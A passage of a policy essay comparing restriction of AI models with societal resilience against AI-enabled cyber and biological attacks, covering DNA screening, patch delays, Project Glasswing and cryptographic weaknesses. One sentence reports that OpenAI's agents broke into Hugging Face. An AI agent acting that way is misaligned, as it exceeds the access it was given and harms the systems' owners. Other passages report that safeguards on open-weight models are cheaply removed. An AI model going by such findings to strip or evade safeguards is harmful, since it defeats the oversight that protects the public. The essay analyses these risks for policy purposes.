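He presents this as something that might be necessary in an extreme case, and acknowledges that it could make tyranny far easier to impose. False alarms would also be a practical problem. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 8 billion people each day, officers would have to review 8 million innocent people. They could keep up only with better software or a very large staff, and they would be strongly tempted to act on weak evidence if each missed attacker could destroy a city.

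Few of RAND's recommended measures come close to this. A company can limit its monitoring to dangerous subjects, such as requests for help with pathogens. Firms can share a warning about an account without sharing its conversations. DNA companies can already screen orders while keeping the customer's sequence private. A law could require a court's permission before police see a user's name, set a deadline for deleting the records of people whom reviewers clear, and forbid any other use of the data.

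Because of these limits, monitoring will miss some attackers. A firm that deletes its records after 30 days can't connect a question in January with an equipment order in June, and warnings stripped of detail are harder to combine. How much detection to give up for privacy depends on how much harm one missed attacker could do. A society can tolerate missing many financial fraudsters to protect customers' privacy. RAND's kind of monitoring is easier to defend against a disease that could kill tens of millions, provided it stays confined to biology and somebody independent checks that it does.

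## The case for rapid response and resilience first

An attacker who uses an open-weight model in private may go unnoticed until the day of the attack. People who put rapid response and resilience first plan for such attacks. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, so they would put most effort into making hospitals, power grids, software and whole populations harder to damage and quicker to recover. A RAND paper from March 2026, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made resilience a research field of its own, partly because preventing misuse had proved difficult.

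### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against long-term restriction of AI models in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a response to Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She agrees with them that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but disagrees that governments can indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

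Her reason is that building the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching a level that someone has already reached costs less every year, because chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. The computing power to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could provide the same performance for a tenth of that.

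Suppose a dangerous capability first costs $100 million to build, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. At first a regulator has to watch only a few companies. After four years the capability costs $1 million, which many universities and criminal gangs could afford. After eight years it costs $10,000, and the regulator has to watch individuals.

Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Export controls on chips can limit who builds the largest systems, but terrorists need only a model good enough to help with their attack. She compares controlling a fixed level of capability to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where a weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first guard enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because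 soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner also criticises opponents of restriction who stop at this point, since the danger remains. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies rework their computer security, build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and plan how to restart an economy after a major cyberattack. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

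Developers can make the buffer end later by keeping new models private and delaying open releases, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biology. Toner therefore supports some restriction, provided it is temporary and people use the time to prepare.

### One chokepoint or many defences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026). They consider restriction brittle because it depends entirely on AI companies. One breakthrough that made capable models cheap to train could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences. Resilience spreads the defences among software makers, hospitals, DNA suppliers and many others, so no single breakthrough removes them all.

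Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to become harsher as they fail. Because open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, a government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open releases, then public access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They also set a higher bar for measures that act on predicted harm, burden people who have not caused it, or bypass legislatures.

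After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions on encryption, which now protects online shopping and banking.

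Computer worms, which spread on their own from machine to machine, are a closer parallel to AI misuse. They caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Companies responded by writing safer browsers and operating systems, distributing fixes faster and paying outsiders to report flaws, and governments did not restrict computers. Defenders also adopted fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm.

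These cases support Kapoor and Narayanan's argument better for software than for biology. Encryption is mainly defensive, and engineers could clean up after most worms. The closest historical case to a weapon that kills on a large scale is nuclear weapons, where control worked, at great cost. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. But a biological attack does have bottlenecks, in materials, equipment and practical skill. They therefore recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to get past these checks.

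Those measures are prevention, though their advocates call them resilience. Toner's list also includes DNA screening. The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore mostly about whether to restrict AI itself. Kapoor and Narayanan would also impose some duties on AI companies. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, they argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

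### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues provide a method for finding defences that do not depend on restricting AI. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three by helping people avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy its effects.

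One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons company's staff, aiming to steal its designs and sell them to a hostile government. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make prosecution a credible threat.

If the emails arrive anyway, the company can defend itself with staff training and software that warns of suspicious messages. It can also limit access to a few people and require a colleague's approval to open the designs, so that one stolen password is not enough. If the criminal still gets the files, false documents already stored among the real ones can reduce some of the damage by leaving the buyer unsure what to trust. The government can also try to keep engineers who know how to use the designs from going to work for the buyer.

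These defences work whether or not the criminal used AI, so the money is well spent even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than expected. But they protect only one company, while a model that refuses to write the emails protects every company, at least until the criminal finds another model.

Some harms also have no remedy. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that a harm left unchecked even briefly may become permanent. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out. That process can be slow; governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

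### How a software flaw gets repaired

Software is the most promising field for rapid response because one repair can protect millions of machines. When someone privately reports a flaw, the program's maintainers write and publish a fix. Everyone who runs the program then has to install it quickly, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, show how long the chain of steps in a response can be. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a server before the website's own software handled the request, so website owners could not protect themselves by updating their own code. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released fixes for the four versions it supported.

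GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes how the fix then had to reach servers. Many servers get PHP from a Linux distributor, which has to prepare its own version of the fix. Red Hat, one of the largest, still had no fix for one of its PHP packages the next day. Other servers run software from container images, ready-made bundles that somebody has to rebuild to include the fix. An image built on another image gets the fix only after the maintainers of the underlying image have updated it. Finally, each server's owner has to install the new version and restart every process that uses PHP. Users of PHP 8.1 and older got no official release, only source code corrections that some distributors packaged.

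Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before they became public, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). By October 26, researchers had found that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of 24 firewalls in four countries. The firewalls' management pages ran on PHP, which their owners may well not have known. Confirmed break-ins were still much rarer than attempts, partly because an attack built for one server seldom works on another without changes.

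The harm a software flaw does depends largely on the owners who are slowest to fix it. If 95% of a million servers have the fix, an attacker can still scan the internet for the other 50,000 and attack only those. Schools, small hospitals and local governments are likely to own some of them, since they often have old systems and few technicians. A hospital can limit the damage by dividing its network into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest, and by keeping backups offline. The backups let it rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, but it cannot recall patient records that the intruder has already copied.

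Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more may depend on this last step. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it. He wants powerful security tools to be widely available, with monitoring for abuse, because he thinks the advantage goes to whoever adopts them fastest. His argument is convincing for large software companies, but less so for a small hospital whose technician has the same access to AI and no time to use it.

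OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to buy, but it also calls for governments to require AI companies and users to secure their own systems. Nathan Lambert, who supports open-weight models, had second thoughts in October 2026 after PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws became public within days. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* he wrote that the risks of AI in cybersecurity had begun to materialise, but he also thought that reports of overstretched emergency teams looked like "the system working", since more people were repairing flaws. The risks could be growing while the system still works, as long as the teams keep up with the repairs.

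### Delay, detect, defend

No defense against disease can reach millions of people overnight, as a software update can. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the best-developed plan for this problem in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic on their own. He also thought that some attackers, whom he calls zealots, want mass death for its own sake and can be deterred only by the belief that every attack open to them will fail.

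Delay, the preventive part of the plan, is meant to gain time to build the other two parts. Esvelt wants governments to screen all DNA synthesis and to stop funding work that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics, backed by an international treaty modelled on nuclear test bans. He believes these measures would do almost no harm to science, but researchers who study such viruses would probably disagree.

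Detection relies on every pandemic agent carrying genetic material and spreading exponentially. Laboratories would read all the genetic material in sewage from airports and arriving planes every day, and software would look for any sequence whose share kept growing. This method needs no list of known threats, so it could catch a new virus or a slow one like HIV, which can infect people for years before they become ill. Esvelt estimated that a system covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and a basic network at major airports worldwide only tens of millions. Once the network found a threat, more sensitive tests for that agent could map how far it had spread.

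Esvelt thinks defence means preventing infection, because vaccines will arrive too late. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus's genome, but testing, manufacture and distribution take much longer. The American and G7 plans aimed for a vaccine within 100 days. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced in November 2021. A virus released in several airports at once would have a head start over omicron because it would begin spreading from several places.

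If cases double every three days from a single infection, they pass eight billion in 99 days unless something slows them. If they double every six days, there are only about 100,000 cases after 100 days. A vaccine ready in 100 days could therefore be useful if other measures halved the speed of spread, but without them it would arrive after most people had been infected.

People took fewer precautions against omicron than they would against a disease that killed a third of those infected. Fear would slow the spread of such a disease, but it would also keep workers away from power stations, water plants and food depots. Esvelt's first priority is therefore to protect the workers who keep society running. He estimates that they make up about 10% of the American population, half of them in healthcare. He wants a stockpile of protective equipment that governments could deliver to them as soon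 as an outbreak was detected, and he put the cost at less than $300 per person.

The equipment Esvelt wanted did not exist when he wrote. It would probably be a powered respirator, in which a small pump blows filtered air into a mask. It would have to protect an untrained person who wore it badly, leave most of the face visible, and be comfortable enough to wear all day. Protecting against measles would be difficult. He estimates that a person sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, and that a good respirator would let through one to six. He would add germicidal light inside the device to deal with those.

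### Clean air and faster vaccines

Respirators work only if people wear them, and people may not if they do not fear the disease. Cleaner air protects even those who take no precautions. Ventilation helps, and planes replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, but doing the same in every building would be expensive and noisy. Esvelt is more hopeful about ultraviolet light with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres. It kills viruses and bacteria, but the outermost layer of skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb it before it reaches living cells.

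A dose of one to two millijoules of far-UVC light per square centimetre removes about 90% of the pathogens in the air, and a second dose removes 90% of what is left. In 2022, American guidelines allowed skin exposure of up to 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Spread over eight hours, that is about one millijoule per minute, enough to remove most airborne pathogens every minute or two. That is too slow to protect two people talking face to face, who breathe each other's air within seconds. Esvelt proposes brighter lamps that switch on only when someone speaks or coughs, if further studies find them safe. Nobody had yet tested how much the lamps reduce infections in a human population.

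Vaccines are a second line of defence in this plan. Esvelt supports building vaccine factories around the world and preparing trials in advance, in which researchers would vaccinate the contacts of infected people to test the vaccine and contain the outbreak at the same time. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Esvelt wants those too, but warns that a capable attacker could alter a virus to escape any publicly known treatment.

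A researcher who studies how viruses jump between species took a more optimistic view in *War on the Rocks* in October 2026, arguing that the ability to counter pandemics of familiar viruses is the foundation of defence because AI tools can modify known viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. This favours preparing vaccines and drugs for those virus families in advance. But the researcher also wrote that AI can already help moderately skilled people alter viruses to evade existing drugs, which supports Esvelt's warning. Respirators and clean air avoid this problem because their effectiveness depends much less on which virus is spreading.

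### Who pays, and who waits

Resilience needs money long before anyone can see the benefit. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each company or government has a reason to spend too little. Britain's AI Security Institute had offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. OpenAI's foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for a range of causes that includes resilience. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, which makes it harder to argue for larger budgets.

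Kapoor and Narayanan offer a political explanation for why the United States has not built resilience. A president can restrict a few AI companies with an order, and the cost falls on the firms that created the risk. Resilience requires new laws, budgets, cooperation between agencies, and work by thousands of local organisations. They argue that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. That is good advice, but the obstacles they describe are also a reason to doubt that the United States will build resilience. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep advanced models from attackers may divert money and political attention from upgrading computer systems.

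One way around the problem is to choose defences that pay for themselves. Esvelt expects employers to install germicidal lamps because common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 per worker. In 2022, the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. If ten people worked in that space, preventing all their infections would save about $20,000, so the lamps would barely pay for themselves even if they worked perfectly. They would need to become much cheaper, or governments would have to subsidise them. Bengio and colleagues list other incentives, including tax credits, promises to buy a product once someone develops it, and liability for companies that cause harm.

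Poorer places would still get defences last. Esvelt expected much of humanity to lack adequate protection for years, and wanted well-prepared countries to deter attacks that would also strike the poor. Deterrence would not stop the zealots he describes. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems.

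Richer institutions have a selfish reason to help weaker ones, because they depend on them. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A well-protected hospital still depends on the local water company.

### If AI moves too fast

The plan works only if defenders prepare faster than dangerous capabilities spread. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this a condition for open releases to reduce risk overall. If preparing for a threat takes three years and the buffer before the capability spreads lasts one, society is exposed for two years. Delaying open model releases by a year or finishing the preparations a year sooner would halve that exposure.

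Several threats at once are worse, because the same experts have to deal with all of them. Suppose a new threat appears every year and those experts need two years to deal with each one. After six years they will have dealt with three, and three more will be waiting. Toner admits that her strategy might not work in such conditions. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval, international conflict and AI systems that people could not control, she would not "particularly like our chances". A buffer could also disappear suddenly if someone found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

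Toner still prefers adaptation to indefinite restriction, partly because local governments and companies can start on it without waiting for an international agreement. Very fast progress would also weaken restriction, since the cost of copying a capability would probably fall faster too, but it would make each month of delay more valuable. For open-weight models, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends both controlling the models at their source and preparing for misuse, and warns that threats may not stay limited for long.

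When Toner pressed people who call for nonproliferation, she found that many wanted to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. She considers this close to her own view. It is a weaker measure than the international agreement against release that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

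## Do restrictions buy enough time to prepare?

Supporters of prevention and of response both want dangerous AI capabilities to spread slowly for a while. They disagree about how long a restriction can hold and whether defenders can do enough in that time. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, and they want governments to use that time to build resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement that would hold much longer. Researchers have measured how fast capabilities spread and how fast defenders make repairs, though much better for software than for biology.

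### How far behind open-weight models are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most direct measurement in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two new open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. The models attempted 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. They also attacked a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over.

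GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. It got as far on the simulated network as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in 2025, so open models appear to be catching up. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks it slightly understated what the open models could do, because it did not try to tune them. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

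The gap between release dates only approximates how long a restriction holds. The real gap is longer if a company has a capable model for months before releasing it. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model if a closed one has weak safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading developers.

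Open-weight models have hardly any lasting safeguards. RAND found that safeguards were cheap to remove from the models it tested for biological risk, and open models' safeguards likewise did little to hinder AISI's tests of their hacking skills. Steph Guerra told RAND in an interview that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but that it was unclear whether anyone would ever achieve them.

In biology, the gap between open and closed models may already be very small. RAND found their capabilities comparable, while AISI warns that its own results apply only to cyberattacks. If RAND is right, keeping the best closed models away from would-be poisoners delays them only slightly, and most of the remaining delay comes from how hard it is to get materials and do the laboratory work.

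One company's restraint can also lose its effect when a competitor catches up. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for public release. About three weeks later, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The restriction may have bought more time than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that the models were equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

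Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits (working attacks on known flaws). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). By that measure, Anthropic was withholding a capability that attackers could not get elsewhere in May. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, Australia's signals intelligence agency still warned that month that the assumption that attackers would lag "by many months is no longer safe".

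### Controls that wore off

AI restrictions are too new for anyone to have seen one weaken over several years, but economists have studied a similar attempt to cut off a drug's ingredients. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to the drug fell by half, and admissions for treatment fell by about a third. The price returned to its old level within four months, and the other measures were close to theirs within 18 months.

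If hospital admissions recovered steadily over those 18 months, the operation prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months. That is a good result from closing two companies, and it did not depend on anyone using the time to prepare. Drug use does harm every day, so every month of scarcity helps. Preparation matters much more for a rare catastrophe. Suppose the spread of some AI capability adds a 1% chance per year of a disastrous attack. A restriction that delays the spread by six months avoids about half a percentage point of risk, once. If defenders use those six months to build something that halves the risk, they avoid half a percentage point every year afterwards.

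From 2004, American states and then Congress restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated in 2014 that these rules cut the number of domestic meth laboratories by about 36%, but they found no clear fall in use of the drug. Larger producers, many of them in Mexico, could still supply users.

The comparison with drugs fits AI models better than biological weapons. A drug user needs only one seller, and a person who wants help with hacking needs only one capable model without working safeguards. But there is no comparable market for pandemic viruses, so an attacker who can't order DNA can't buy a finished virus instead. Controls on materials should therefore lose effectiveness more slowly than controls on models.

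Studies of displacement among ordinary offenders are more encouraging than the drug figures. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks and street lighting. They found displacement in about a quarter of the observations. In about another quarter, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure did not cover. Where crime did move, the displacement usually offset only part of the benefit.

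How much crime a security measure displaces depends partly on what it leaves unprotected. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell and stayed down. Britain required them only on new cars, starting in 1971, and thieves took older cars instead. A rule that binds only the leading AI developers resembles the British one, because people seeking to misuse AI could still turn to open-weight models and less careful companies.

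How long a restriction delays someone also depends on their motivation. Most of the crimes in the 2009 review were opportunistic, and many burglars give up when they find a locked door. Terrorists appear to be more persistent. Enders and Sandler (1993) found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Similarly, restrictions on AI will probably stop many people who are merely curious or angry for much longer than four to seven months, while a committed group will probably move to the next model as soon as it can.

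### How long repairs take

Once a software flaw becomes public, attackers often move faster than the people repairing it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack had shrunk to days. The agency's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* predicted that AI would shorten it further by 2027. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, found that about a third of the flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they became public.

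Repairs are slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, which attackers can reach directly from the internet. Only 54% of these flaws were fully fixed over the year.

The other 46% matter more than the median of 32 days, which is well within a restriction of four to seven months. If their owners had not finished the repair after a year, lengthening a restriction from four months to seven would have helped few of them. An extra month of restriction helps only to the extent that defenders use it, and many owners were doing very little.

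The NCSC's annual review for 2026 supports this. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the agency drew on 337 incidents and found that most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses. Even groups linked to governments often got in through flaws that already had a fix. The agency observed attackers using AI, but none of that use had created a new type of attack. In these cases the defenders already had the knowledge they needed but lacked staff, money or a sense of urgency.

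The review also concluded that people cannot find and fix flaws by hand as fast as machines can find them, and that the long-term answer is technology that rules out whole classes of flaw. That approach is sensible, but rebuilding old systems takes years, so a short restriction could cover only the start of the work.

Vaccines take longer than software repairs even when everything goes well. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, by far the fastest development on record. The developers had a head start from years of research into related coronaviruses. Distribution took longer still. By the start of November 2021, about half of the world's population had received a first dose, but fewer than one person in twenty in low-income countries had.

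The 326 days began with the outbreak, whereas a restriction on AI gives defenders time before one. A restriction therefore cannot speed up development of a vaccine against an unknown virus, but it can give governments time for the preparations Esvelt wants. Those preparations take years, far longer than the lag of a few months between closed and open models. Controls on DNA and laboratory equipment could last long enough, which is a reason to judge prevention in biology by how well it protects materials.

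### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders can use a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model. Early members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

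Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla, which owns its code and employs people to repair it, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies using a separate Anthropic product, based on a less capable public model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies working on their own code.

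Open-source software, which companies build into their products, was much harder to repair. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By May 22 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 (about 91%) were real and 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

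Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public records again around the start of September. The table compares his figures, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), with figures for May from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance. The figures cover flaws of every severity.

| | May 22, 2026 | About September 1, 2026 |
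|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in the public ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

Even if the higher figure for repairs is right, the backlog grew. Maintainers fixed about 320 more flaws over these three and a half months, while Anthropic reported about 950 more. Allowing for reports that Anthropic later withdrew, the number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 1,900. Roughly 23,600 possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, and reporting them at the same pace would take about seven years. These rates are approximate because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice. Most of the unreported flaws are less urgent than the ones it chose to report early.

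Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. So for free software, the head start will almost certainly end before most of the work is done. Anthropic identified verifying, reporting and fixing flaws as the bottleneck, and said it would shift its support towards those tasks.

How much this matters depends on how many flaws there are to find. Fixing nine serious flaws leaves an attacker only one to find if the program has ten, but hardly helps if it has a thousand. The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that careful maintainers can fix nearly all the flaws. After they had used several AI tools on the code, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Sceptics cite this as evidence that the model is overrated. It is also good news for curl, because an attacker with the same model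 would presumably find very little too.

Garrity is more doubtful about the quality of the findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This shows that other people find the same flaws independently, and some of them will be attackers, so delaying a report until someone checks it carries a risk.

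Epoch AI's June review leaves open whether the restriction was responsible for the benefits. Serious flaws published by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from spending more on the search. It found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves maintainers' time.

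The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its figures. His objection does not affect Epoch AI's clearest result, which was about writing exploits. If older models could already find flaws, defenders did not need exclusive access to start searching, but keeping the new model private still denied attackers a better tool for turning flaws into attacks. The restriction may therefore have helped mainly by slowing attackers, and the money mainly by speeding up defenders.

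### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies had told the US government promptly, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

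Here the companies are restricting knowledge as well as access to a model, so the restriction lasts only until someone else makes a similar discovery. Two teams made such findings separately within a few months, which is worrying even if they found different weaknesses. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Keeping quiet would have avoided this, but banks, hospitals and phone companies would have had no reason to hurry.

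Both companies had been several years away from switching their own systems to the new standards, but they moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Few organisations can move that fast. An executive order in 2026 had already brought the US government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Under the British timetable, large organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

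The work is uneven because some systems are much easier to update than others. The network company Cloudflare reported that 73% of the human traffic reaching it already used post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Browsers and large websites update often, so ordinary users got this protection without doing anything. Equipment is harder to update. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that the parts of a device that check whether its built-in software is genuine may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Owners would then have to replace the hardware.

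Secrets that an adversary has already copied pose a further problem. The NSA believes that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for such cases. An organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to switch to safer cryptography, and z is the number of years before an adversary can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and it switches at the end of 2030, four years after the announcement. Records that it sends just before the switch are safe only if no adversary that has stored them can break the old cryptography until the end of 2050, so z has to be at least 24 years. Switching in mid-2027 would reduce that to 20 and a half years. A fast switch protects everything the hospital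 sends afterwards, but it does nothing for records that someone has already copied, however well OpenAI and Anthropic keep their methods secret.

The new standards might also need to be replaced. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a theoretical result about the mathematics behind two of them. The company said the result did not break either standard in practice, but left the company somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Experts quoted by The Free Press Journal advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards and to make their systems easy to change again.

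Defenders are best off when someone finds a weakness before anyone depends on the system. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped its researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. No working system used HAWK, so nothing needed repair. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is already changing its cryptography and can still choose what to adopt. His argument is good for standards that are still candidates, but weaker for equipment already in use, such as power station controls meant to last 20 years.

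The US government said in December that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If that remains true for several years, withholding the methods will have given large organisations enough time to prepare. If a third laboratory publishes a similar finding next spring, most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers won't be ready, although the two companies nearly will be.

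### A harder test falls

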